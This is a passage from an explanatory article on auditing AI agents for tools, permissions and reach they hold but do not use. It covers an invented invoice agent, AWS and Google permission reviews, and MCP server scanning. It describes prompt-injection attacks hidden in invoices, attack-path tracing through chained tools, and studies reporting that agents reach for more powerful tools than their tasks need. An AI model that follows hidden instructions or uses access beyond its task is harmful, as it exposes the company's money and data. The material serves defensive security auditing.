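# Auditing deployed AI systems for capabilities, tools and data they can reach but do not use

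## What it means to reach something without using it

Auditing a deployed AI system means examining it in the setting where it works, to find out what it does there and what else it could do. Most deployed systems can reach more than they use, including software functions they never call, records they never read, network connections that nobody knew were open, and skills that no user has ever asked for. This unused access has grown with the spread of *agents*, which are AI models that run in a loop, call software functions known as *tools*, and act on the results. It matters because an attacker who takes over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads, gains everything the agent can reach, including what it doesn't normally use. An agent may also turn to an unfamiliar tool on its own when the usual one fails.

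An invented case shows why the surplus is hard to measure. A company runs an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders, and enters the approved amounts in the accounts. The company has given it 40 tools. Over 90 days and 3,000 sessions, the agent calls 14 of them and leaves 26 unused.

Two of the 26 idle tools are necessary. One files the company's annual tax return, which falls due outside the 90 days. The other recalls payments sent to the wrong account, and no payment went astray in those 90 days. A reviewer who had only the logs would probably propose removing all 26. The agent would finish every task without three of the 14 tools it does use. It looks up exchange rates although the accounting system converts currencies itself, searches the web for suppliers' home pages, and searches the staff directory for an approver whose name already appears on the purchase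 order.

| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Unused | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

The company should therefore remove 27 tools (26 − 2 + 3). Although the two totals are close, the sets differ by five tools. If the company acted on the logs alone, it would break the tax filing and the payment recall, and keep three tools that the agent can do without.

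The agent can also reach a payment key, a string of characters that the company's bank accepts as proof that the sender may move money. An engineer left the key in a settings file, and no inventory lists it. The agent's file reader can open that file, and its document fetcher can send a request to any web address. Both tools are among the 11 that the agent uses and needs, so removing all 27 surplus tools would leave the key just as reachable.

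### Four kinds of access

*Reach* is everything the system could use from its present position, including whatever it could obtain by using what it already has. The agent's reach includes the 40 tools, the key, and whatever the key opens at the bank. *Granted access* is what someone deliberately gave the system, which here is the 40 tools. *Used access* is the part of its reach that the system is recorded as using in a stated period, which auditors call the observation window. Here, that is 14 tools in 90 days. *Needed access* is the part of its reach without which the system would fail tasks it is meant to do, which here is 13 tools.

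Reach is the difficult part to establish because it has to be traced step by step. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with a user named O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could open a certain file, one checks whether O'Hara has access to it, then whether O'Hara may change the rule about who has access, then whether O'Hara may change the rule about who changes that rule, and so on. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) similarly defines an agent's "effective authority" as every operation the agent can cause its deployment to perform, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. The payment key falls under this definition.

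*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring how long an agent's permissions outlast their purpose. It distinguishes the authority a workflow requires, the authority someone has granted, the authority the agent can reach, and the authority it exercises. The paper notes that granted and reachable authority differ once a deployment contains credentials or lets one system act on behalf of another. The simulator used in the experiments had neither, so the two were identical there, and the paper leaves it to auditors of real deployments to check both.

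They also divide required authority into what the agent needs now and what it will need later. In their example, a workflow has three steps: read an object, change a configuration, and send a message. Each step requires one permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two more than it needs at each step, for a total excess of six across the three steps, even though the job requires all three permissions. Similarly, the agent needs the tax-filing tool over the year, but the tool is surplus in nearly every session. A claim that access is "needed" is therefore incomplete without the tasks and period it covers. The 13 tools in the invoice case are those needed for a full year's work, including occasional mishaps.

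### How an agent comes to hold forty tools

The language model inside an agent only produces output, usually text. The software around it supplies the task, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. When the model outputs a tool request, with the tool's name and the values to pass to it, the software makes the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a request. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework from Singapore, identify four components in an agent: the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. They caution against analysing agents tool by tool, since a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can allow an agent both to read proposed changes and to commit code. A count of an agent's tools calls for the same caution,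 because one tool that runs arbitrary commands may extend the agent's reach further than a dozen that each look up a single fact.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that each new data source had previously required its own custom connection. With MCP, the owner of a data source can build one server, and any application that follows the standard can connect to it as a client. Developers download the project's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The part of the specification on tool calls, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes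 the exchange. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, its description and the inputs it takes. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the result goes back to the model. Two details in the specification matter to an auditor. A server may vary its list according to the client's credentials, so two clients can receive different lists from the same server. The result of a call may also include links to files or other resources that need not appear in the server's own listing of resources.

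The standard makes it easy to connect a server, and the model usually gets access to everything on it. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream practice, in which the system grants authority once for a whole session and writes every tool from every connected server into the model's instructions. A company that connects an accounting server for three of its tools also grants the model all the others.

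This conflicts with *least privilege*, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reasons were that it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. They judge a privilege by whether the job requires it, regardless of whether the program uses it. A reviewer who removes whatever the logs show as unused is applying a different and easier test.

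Actual systems are far from meeting either standard. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they should. The 1% figure measures use, so, as with the tax-filing tool, some unknown part of the other 99% may be necessary on rare occasions. Their running example, a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token, is a close real counterpart of the invoice agent. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository that its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires the assistant to write code.

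Studies have also found the opposite discrepancy, in which agents use tools they do not need. Luo and colleagues examined a simulated operations assistant with 47 tools. One of its regular tasks was to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. The agent called its command-line terminal in 31% of runs. When they removed the terminal, it read a copy of the logs through another tool, and its success rate changed by no more than noise. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they commonly choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a temporary failure. Such an agent's call log therefore reflects its habits as well as the needs of its tasks.

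### What a system can touch and what it can do

The surplus includes the model's own skills as well as the things outside the model discussed so far. The most useful vocabulary for those skills comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A system's *behaviours* are the actions and outputs it produces, together with the context in which they occur. Its *affordances* are the resources and opportunities in its environment through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Its *propensities* are its tendencies to express one behaviour over another. A chatbot that refuses to write abuse has a propensity against writing it, but users who trick it into complying show that it has the ability.

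Sharkey and colleagues then distinguish three senses of capability, according to which affordances one assumes:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything that a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A model in cold storage is still capable of conversation in this sense, although nobody can converse with it until someone loads it.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
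- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

Their example of a reachable capability involves a calculator. Suppose that a model such as GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable capabilities, because it could find a calculator online and use it to get the sum. The invoice agent's payment key works like the calculator. The agent has no tool for sending money to an arbitrary account, but it can do so in two steps with what it has. Inspecting its 40 tools one at a time would not reveal this.

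A later report from the same organisation, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), adds a distinction between affordances and permissions. A system may have technical access to a social media site but no authorisation to post, or it may have the authorisation but no way to connect to the site. In the second case, the permission has no effect until the connection exists. A list of granted permissions can therefore omit tools the system can reach and include tools it can't, such as one whose server has been down for a year. The payment key is more worrying because the bank would accept it even though nobody authorised the agent to use it.

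The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Khoo and colleagues use "capability" for the actions that an agent can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources, and count the agent's components and design among its affordances. In computer security, the word has an older meaning, defined by Saltzer and Schroeder as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to some object. That definition nearly covers the payment key but excludes a talent for bookkeeping. "Access" is a safer word for what a system can reach, and "ability" for what it can do.

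Abilities that have never shown up in the logs differ in how much it would take to bring them out. An *unused ability* is something the system would do as deployed but that no task has called for. The invoice agent has never translated a supplier's letter from Portuguese, but it would do so tomorrow if an employee asked. A *latent ability* appears only after stronger elicitation than the deployment provides, where elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, added tools or further training. The model behind the invoice agent might be able to find security flaws in the accounting software after some weeks of specialised training, but not in response to any request an employee might type. An *absent ability* is one that the model lacks and no elicitation can bring out. Stix and colleagues define capability as performance under ideal conditions, with the best elicitation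 and ample resources, and note that performance in realistic conditions may be very different. Latent abilities are those that appear under the ideal conditions but not the realistic ones.

Auditors of access ask what the agent can touch and whether its work requires it, while auditors of ability ask what the agent could do with those things. The two answers can change independently. Sharkey and colleagues observe that giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. The reverse case, in which the model becomes more capable while its access stays the same, is easier to overlook. If the company replaces the model in its invoice agent with a stronger one, the 40 tools and the stray key stay in place and an access review would find nothing new, but the new model might recognise what the key is when the old one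 would have missed it.

Four approaches to finding the surplus have developed, mostly in separate professions. Cloud-security teams read logs, and their permission reviews aim to reduce the difference between rights granted and rights used, as *Ajar* (2026) notes. Security engineers who map the paths open to an attacker try to list everything within reach. Researchers on agent permissions, including Luo and colleagues, remove access and see whether the task still succeeds, and *Aletheia* (2026), a method for testing the permissions of coding agents, does the same. Organisations that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research, test abilities directly.

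## Reading the logs to find unused access

Cloud and identity engineers commonly treat access left unused for a set period as excess that a reviewer should flag for removal. They developed this rule for employees and ordinary software, and the large cloud providers have built it into their products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now recommends it for agents too. In *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, AWS advises customers to base an agent's permissions on records of what the agent has done, and to check again for unused access every quarter.

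The rule is attractive mainly because it takes little work to apply. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the agent's work or run experiments on it, so one engineer can check thousands of agents and repeat the check every day. A permission the agent never used during the period brought the company nothing, but an attacker who took over the agent could have exploited it. Removing it is also fairly safe, because the agent would still have permission for every call it made in the period. Google Cloud similarly promises never to recommend a role that excludes a permission the account has used in the last 90 days. In the invoice example, the rule is right about 24 of the 26 tools it flags and misses only three surplus ones.

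### From a list of grants to a list of findings

The method has five steps, shown here on the invoice agent.

1. List everything that someone has granted. The invoice agent has 40 tools, and each carries permissions in the accounting system or elsewhere.
2. Choose the observation window, here 90 days, and collect the record of every call made in it.
3. Match each call to an identity and a permission. A record that someone looked up a purchase order is useful only if the reviewer can tell whether the agent or a clerk did it, and which permission the accounting system checked.
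4. Subtract what the agent used from what it holds. This leaves 26 tools (40 − 14).
5. Rank the remainder by the harm that misuse could do. If one of the 26 can change suppliers' bank details, it belongs near the top, because a thief could use it to redirect payments. A tool that looks up public holidays belongs at the bottom.

Ranking helps a reviewer who has time for only a few findings, but it doesn't make those findings more likely to be correct. The company needs the payment-recall tool, but the tool would appear near the top of the list for removal because it can move money.

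The third step depends on what each log entry contains. The US standards agency NIST sets a minimum in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AU-3, an audit record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities involved. An agent's log needs more detail. Each entry should identify both the agent and the person it was working for, the credential the agent presented, the values it passed to the tool, and the resource the call accessed. It should also include a session number so the reviewer can connect the call to a task.

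If the invoice agent's log records only tool names, the reviewer can see that the agent used its file reader thousands of times, but not whether it ever opened the settings file that contains the bank's payment key. The reviewer can check that if the log also includes the values passed to the file reader, in this case file names.

### What AWS and Google measure

AWS offers this subtraction in three forms. The most basic is *last-accessed information*, which gives the date and time an account last tried to reach each AWS service. For many management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, it also gives the date of the last attempt. The service data go back at least 400 days, long enough to include a yearly task like the invoice agent's tax filing.

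These data count attempts, so a service can appear as used even if AWS refused every request. The data on single actions leave out operations on stored data, such as reading a file. They also leave out PassRole, a permission that lets an account give a set of permissions to an AWS service, which then acts with them. An auditor therefore can't tell from the action data whether an agent that holds PassRole has ever used it.

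*Unused-access findings* apply a threshold to the last-accessed data. The customer sets a number of days, and a program called IAM Access Analyzer checks every account against it. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the program reports any permission, password, access key or role that has gone unused for longer than that. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) The default is 90 days. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* explains that Security Hub customers can't change this threshold and that the service re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours. AWS (2024) added recommendations to the findings, so customers with unused permissions now receive a trimmed policy to replace the old one.

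*Generated policies* instead start from nothing and add whatever the logs show in use. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes how an administrator selects up to 90 days of records from CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs calls. Access Analyzer then drafts a policy from the services and actions it finds there. For some services it can't identify the actions, and the administrator has to add them by hand. The analysis includes denied calls, so an administrator should check that the draft doesn't grant the agent something AWS had refused it. AWS tells customers to use CloudTrail itself for auditing, not policy generation.

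Google's version, the IAM recommender, compares the permissions in an account's roles with those the account used in the last 90 days, and suggests revoking a role or replacing it with a smaller one. To prevent mistakes like the loss of the tax-filing tool, it also uses a machine-learning model, described in Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, to predict which unused permissions the account is likely to need. The model learns partly from permissions that accounts across Google Cloud tend to use together. If accounts that use permissions A and B often use C as well, the recommender will tend to keep C for an account that has so far used only A and B. The model also learns from the sets of permissions that Google bundles into its standard roles.

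The recommender also ranks its suggestions, putting roles that open stored data to the public first and the broad owner, editor and viewer roles second. All other roles share the lowest priority. The ranking is based on how widely a role opens access, so it would give the same priority to a narrow role for changing suppliers' bank details and a narrow role for looking up public holidays.

Google's definition of use could cause trouble with agents in particular, because the recommender counts a permission as used even if a program only checks whether it has it. An agent that checked all its permissions at the start of each session would seem to have no unused ones. Google Cloud also warns that it can't guarantee that a recommendation will never cut off access someone needs, and customers decide whether to apply each one.

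### Idle agents and idle permissions

The method also works on whole agents. If an agent hasn't run within the window, all its access is unused, and the reviewer doesn't need to match calls to permissions. Suppose the company built a pilot version of its invoice agent with the same 40 tools, then stopped using it but never switched it off. A review of the working agent would miss the pilot, but a list of all agents sorted by last run date, oldest first, would show it near the top.

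Such agents seem to be common. The security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. About a quarter of the dormant agents accepted web requests without a signature to prove who had sent them, so someone outside the organisation could still start them, and they would run with all their stored credentials and connections.

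Some of the agents in the 76% were probably between runs, since Arrakis found agents on weekly, monthly and quarterly schedules. A quarterly agent runs about every 91 days and counts as dormant once it has been idle for more than 60, so on any given day about a third of quarterly agents would count as dormant. None of them would be idle for 180 days unless it missed a run, so the 44% is the better estimate of how many agents have been abandoned, although it may still include a few that run yearly.

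Another security company, Token Security, found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never been used but still had working credentials. The figure has no stated minimum age for the chatbots, so some may have been new. The company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, told Help Net Security (*AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, 2026) that organisations treat these agents as disposable experiments. Business users often create them outside the normal process for reviewing access, so it may be unclear who should shut them down.

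The largest published figures on unused permissions are for human workers. *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), a study by the software company Oso with the data-security company Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. Much of the other 96% belonged to people who had no need to open the application. In most applications, only 4 workers in 100 took any action during the period. Among workers who used at least one permission, 83% of permissions went unused. This figure is the better comparison for an agent in regular use, such as the invoice agent, which leaves 26 of its 40 tools (65%) unused.

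The study counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once. If a worker is allowed to read 1,000 documents and reads one, the study counts the read permission as fully used. Oso therefore reports separately that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

Oso predicts that agents will inherit these idle permissions and use them, because agents run continuously and lack a person's restraint, but its study did not measure agents. Arrakis, Token, Oso and Cyera all sell products that address the problem they measured, and none of their samples represents companies in general. Arrakis studied its own customers, and Oso notes that its data come from companies that already invest in security tools. The finding that a large share of access goes unused is consistent with the figures for cloud accounts in the previous section, but the exact percentages are unlikely to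 apply to any particular company's agents.

### When the log names the wrong user

Finding unused access this way requires logs that attribute each call to the system that made it. Many companies can't attribute calls to their agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It found that 43% of organisations run agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% run them under a human user's identity, and only 36% give an agent its own identity. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use more than one of these arrangements.

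The survey's best-known result is that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did, but that figure counts everyone who could not tell the two apart "very clearly". 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever had initiated them, although only 25% agreed strongly. These are opinions about log quality, and nobody checked them against the logs. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) discloses that the identity company Aembit paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

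Telemetry from another vendor, Nudge Security, supports this. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents that employees build inside project trackers and sales software often run on the employee's own credentials. The log then shows the employee's name for both the employee's actions and the agent's. These agents run on the software provider's systems, not on company devices, and their data often moves directly between cloud services, so the company's own monitoring may have no record of it.

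When an agent runs under a person's login, its unused access looks smaller than it is. Suppose that the invoice agent uses the accounts manager's login, and the manager uses 12 of the 26 functions that the agent leaves idle. The log then shows 26 of the 40 functions in use (the agent's 14 plus the manager's 12) and only 14 idle, so the reviewer keeps 12 functions that the agent has never used. A shared service account has the same effect, because a permission that one agent uses looks used for every agent on the account. Missing records cause the opposite error. If the agent reads purchase orders through a connection that nobody logs, a permission that it uses every day will appear on the list for removal.

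Even a correctly attributed log entry may not show what the agent did. An agent with a command-line terminal can search files, install software, contact other machines and delete records, but a log that records only which tools were called will show only that it called the terminal. The reviewer will mark the terminal as used, although the agent may have needed just one of the thousands of commands available. The invoice agent's document fetcher has a milder form of this problem. If it has only ever contacted three suppliers' sites, nearly all the web addresses it can reach are unused, even though the fetcher itself counts as used.

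Delegation creates a similar gap. Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to a second agent that runs under its own credentials. The first agent receives the result without holding the permissions used to produce it. If the invoice agent asked a payroll agent for an employee's bank details, the payroll system would record a request from the payroll agent, and a review of the invoice agent's permissions would find no access to payroll.

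### Repairing the record

Defenders of the log-based method reply that these are faults in record-keeping that companies can correct, most obviously by giving each agent its own identity. AWS's guidance separates four identities that a single call can involve: the agent, the service role it runs under, the transaction, and the user it acts for. If the log records all four, the reviewer can separate the manager's 12 functions from the agent's 14. Companies also have reason to want this separation for daily operations. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that in the Alliance's survey, 39% of organisations said they relied only on after-the-fact logging and monitoring to control agents' sensitive actions, and 45% chose clearer separation between agents and people as a priority.

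When one tool call can hide many operations, the reviewer needs lower-level logs. The operating system can record each command the terminal runs, and a network gateway can record each address the fetcher contacts. The reviewer can then classify each command or address as used or unused. This produces far more data, and someone has to decide how finely to divide it. At the finest level, nearly everything is unused because an agent contacts only a tiny fraction of the world's web addresses, so the raw percentage of unused access is no longer informative.

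*Provenance tracing* also records how the steps of a run depend on each other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes this record as a graph. Its nodes are the things an agent handled, such as instructions, documents and tool outputs, and the steps it took, such as tool calls and handovers to other agents. Its links show which of these led to which. With this graph, the reviewer could trace the payroll request back to the invoice agent. The reviewer could also see that no later step used the results of the invoice agent's web searches for suppliers' home pages, which would suggest that the agent doesn't need the search tool. These links are only a hint, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as Wang and colleagues point out.

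The technique is still immature. In the works they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, which show any later alteration. Tamper evidence matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to edit a log stored on the same machine. The company should therefore keep the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

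Better logs would still not reveal the invoice agent's payment key, because the subtraction starts from a list of grants and the key is not on it. The subtraction also misses agents that are not in the company's inventory. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 respondents found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security paid for that survey and helped write its questions.

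### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not require anyone to compare access with use. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. A log could serve all three purposes and still lack the detail needed to match each call to a permission.

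The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed it. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities. The high-risk category would include an agent that assessed loan applicants' creditworthiness, but not normally one that matches invoices.

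Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is twice the usual 90-day window. A company that deletes its logs after six months could still miss a task that occurs once a year.

NIST's SP 800-53, from which US federal agencies select their security controls, deals with unused access more directly. In Revision 5, control AC-2(3) calls for an organisation to disable accounts that have been inactive for a period it sets. This covers the idle agents that Arrakis counted, provided that each has its own account. Control AC-6(7) calls for the organisation to review the privileges it has assigned, at intervals it chooses, to check that they are still needed, and to remove or reassign them where necessary. Under this control, a privilege that the work still requires can stay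 even if the logs show no recent use.

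## Listing what a system can reach

Security engineers who map attack paths start with what an agent can reach rather than with logs of what it has done, because the harm it can cause depends on what it could do. A newly deployed agent also has no past use to study. Luo and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to role mining, an established method that infers which permissions a job requires from records of who has held them.

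An attacker who takes over an agent has no reason to stick to what the agent has done before. Text hidden in a supplier's invoice could make the invoice agent call its tool for changing bank details, even if the agent hasn't used that tool in 90 days. Luo and colleagues ran 486 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set, against agents with every tool enabled. Each attack hid instructions in data, and in 58.2% of them the agent took at least one high-risk action, meaning one that changes data, sends it elsewhere or executes something.

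*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% let someone switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% wait for a person's approval before a tool runs. In the rest, the model can call any switched-on tool without approval.

Engineers have three main ways to list what a system can reach. They can read the tools' code, run the tools and watch what they access, or trace how one tool's output can serve as another's input.

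### Reading the code

Static analysis means examining software without running it. The auditor starts with what a server declares about each tool, then searches the source code for operations that affect anything outside the program, such as opening a file, contacting a network address or starting another program. In the invoice example, the file reader's code might open any path it receives without checking that the path leads to the invoice folder.

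*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that automates this search with a set of keywords and text patterns. If a server's code contains `subprocess.run`, a Python instruction that starts another program, the scanner reports that the server can run commands. It combines its findings into a weighted risk score and suggests restrictions, such as limiting the server to read-only access to a single folder.

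Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, applied static analysis to 2,562 MCP applications from an online marketplace. Their program parsed each application's code and checked it against a list of sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 applications, system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237, file operations in 613, and direct memory operations in 25.

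The paper also concludes that less popular applications contain more dangerous operations, because those with 0 to 10 stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the totals for the star groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, so they appear to count applications and not calls. Dividing the paper's other figures by these totals gives the share of each group that contains each kind of operation:

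| GitHub stars | Applications | Network | System | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |
| All | 2,562 | 56% | 48% | 24% |

On this reading, popular applications are more likely to contain system and file operations, perhaps because they are larger programs that do more. An auditor shouldn't take a server's popularity as a sign that its reach is small.

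These counts show what the code contains, not whether a server has more access than it needs. A weather server, for example, has to use the network. A match in the code also doesn't prove that anyone can trigger the operation through a tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used pattern matching to scan 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for security weaknesses and checked 294 of the findings by hand, of which 165 (56%) were correct. The scanner was right 93% of the time about software dependencies with no fixed version, which it can recognise from a single line. It was right only 24% of the time about overly broad access and 17% about command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a system command, because both depend on what the program later does with a value. Li and colleagues looked for plain operations, which are easier to recognise, but they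 give no error rate.

An auditor who relies on the declarations instead of the code will make other mistakes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. To keep the question's wording from biasing the answer, they asked the model once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, then had it resolve any disagreement in a third step. About 10% of the descriptions didn't match the code. One illustration is a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. The most common fault, however, was a description that overstated what the code could do, which makes the auditor's list of what the system can reach too long rather than too short.

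### Running the tools

Dynamic analysis means running the software and observing its behaviour. mcp-sec-audit does this by starting a server in an isolated container and sending test inputs to the server's tools, including inputs an attacker might try. A monitor in the operating system records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. The monitor works the same way whatever programming language the server is written in.

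Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while dynamic analysis flagged all nine. Static analysis missed the JavaScript servers because this scanner's static part can't read JavaScript. The misses are weak evidence against static analysis in general, since Li and colleagues parsed both languages.

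The test also included no harmless servers, so the nine-out-of-nine result doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have been detecting something all five do, such as the ordinary steps by which a JavaScript server starts, rather than their flaws.

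A more basic limit is that dynamic analysis finds only what the test inputs bring out. If an auditor gives the file reader ten paths to invoices, the monitor will record ten invoices and nothing about the settings file that holds the payment key. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, address this by defining a tool's reach in terms of every input an attacker could influence. If E(t, a) is the set of files that tool t reads or writes when it receives input a, then

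Reach(t) = the union of E(t, a) over all inputs a that an attacker can influence.

They compare this with B(t), the files that the tool's description and its deployment justify. A tool has excess reach if Reach(t) includes anything outside B(t). Nobody can try every input, but a single counterexample is enough to prove excess. To find one, they plant a fake credential in a file outside B(t) and run three tests:

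1. They send the tool a malicious input with no restrictions in place. The test succeeds if the reply contains the fake credential.
2. They restrict the tool to B(t) and send it a legitimate input, which should still work.
3. They keep the restriction and repeat the malicious input, which should now fail.

The second test protects against drawing the boundary too tightly, which is a risk because B(t) is an estimate that a language model drafts from the tool's description, inputs and launch settings. The procedure confirmed 150 cases of excess reach.

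Huang, Tang and colleagues also describe a flaw in Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. One tool, which marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, accepted a file from outside the project folder. A second tool, which displays pending changes, then returned that file's contents. Testing each tool separately would have missed the problem because neither would have revealed the file on its own.

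Many servers also fail to run in a test environment. When Huang, Tang and colleagues tried to start 7,222 open-source servers, they succeeded with 86.3% of those in Python and 72.7% of those in Node, a system for running JavaScript, but only 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) therefore describes a scanner that requests a server's list of tools if the server starts, and otherwise looks for tool definitions in its source code. The scanner records which tools could send data out, according to their definitions, separately from the attempts to send data out that it observed. A server may have no observed attempts just because it never started.

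### Servers open to the internet

Source code can't show how a company has configured the server it runs, so *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers. Over four scans in July 2026, the study drew candidate addresses from eleven sources, such as code-hosting sites and internet-wide scanning services, and confirmed 640 MCP servers by opening a session with each. It then ran behavioural tests on 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report.

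Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way to check that a caller has permission. Some of the 380 used fixed passwords or keys instead, so fewer than 380 were open to anyone. The one scan that counted servers whose tools required no credential of any kind found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Across all 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered a way to run system commands without authentication. Most of the evidence for those 687 comes from the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, because the study sent only harmless test commands.

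The live tests also found reach that would not appear in any tool list. One server had a tool that fetched any web address, much like the invoice agent's document fetcher. Padilla pointed it at an internal address from which programs in Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, which suggests that the server tried to contact the address. The study kept no response from the address, and the delay alone doesn't show whether the server could have obtained credentials.

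### Tracing paths from tool to tool

Graph analysis looks for combinations like the one in the Git server. Luo and colleagues represent each tool as a point and draw an arrow from tool A to tool B if A's output could feed B. They add arrows under two rules:

- **Matching types.** Some field in A's output has the same data type as an input that B requires. The auditor can check this from the tools' declarations.
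- **Passed credentials.** In trial runs with every tool enabled, some piece of text from A's output reappears in B's input more often than a set threshold. This rule picks up keys and access codes that the declarations don't mention.

The auditor then chooses an entry point, the tool through which an attacker might first influence the agent, and follows the arrows through the tools the agent is allowed to call. The *blast radius* is the fraction of high-risk tools reachable from the entry point.

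Take five of the invoice agent's tools, and suppose they have the following inputs and outputs:

| Tool | Requires | Returns | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | File name | Supplier number, invoice text | No |
| Supplier lookup | Supplier number | Supplier record | No |
| Bank-details editor | Edit code | Confirmation number | Yes |
| Email sender | Message text | Delivery status | Yes |
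| Payment recall | Payment reference | Recall status | Yes |

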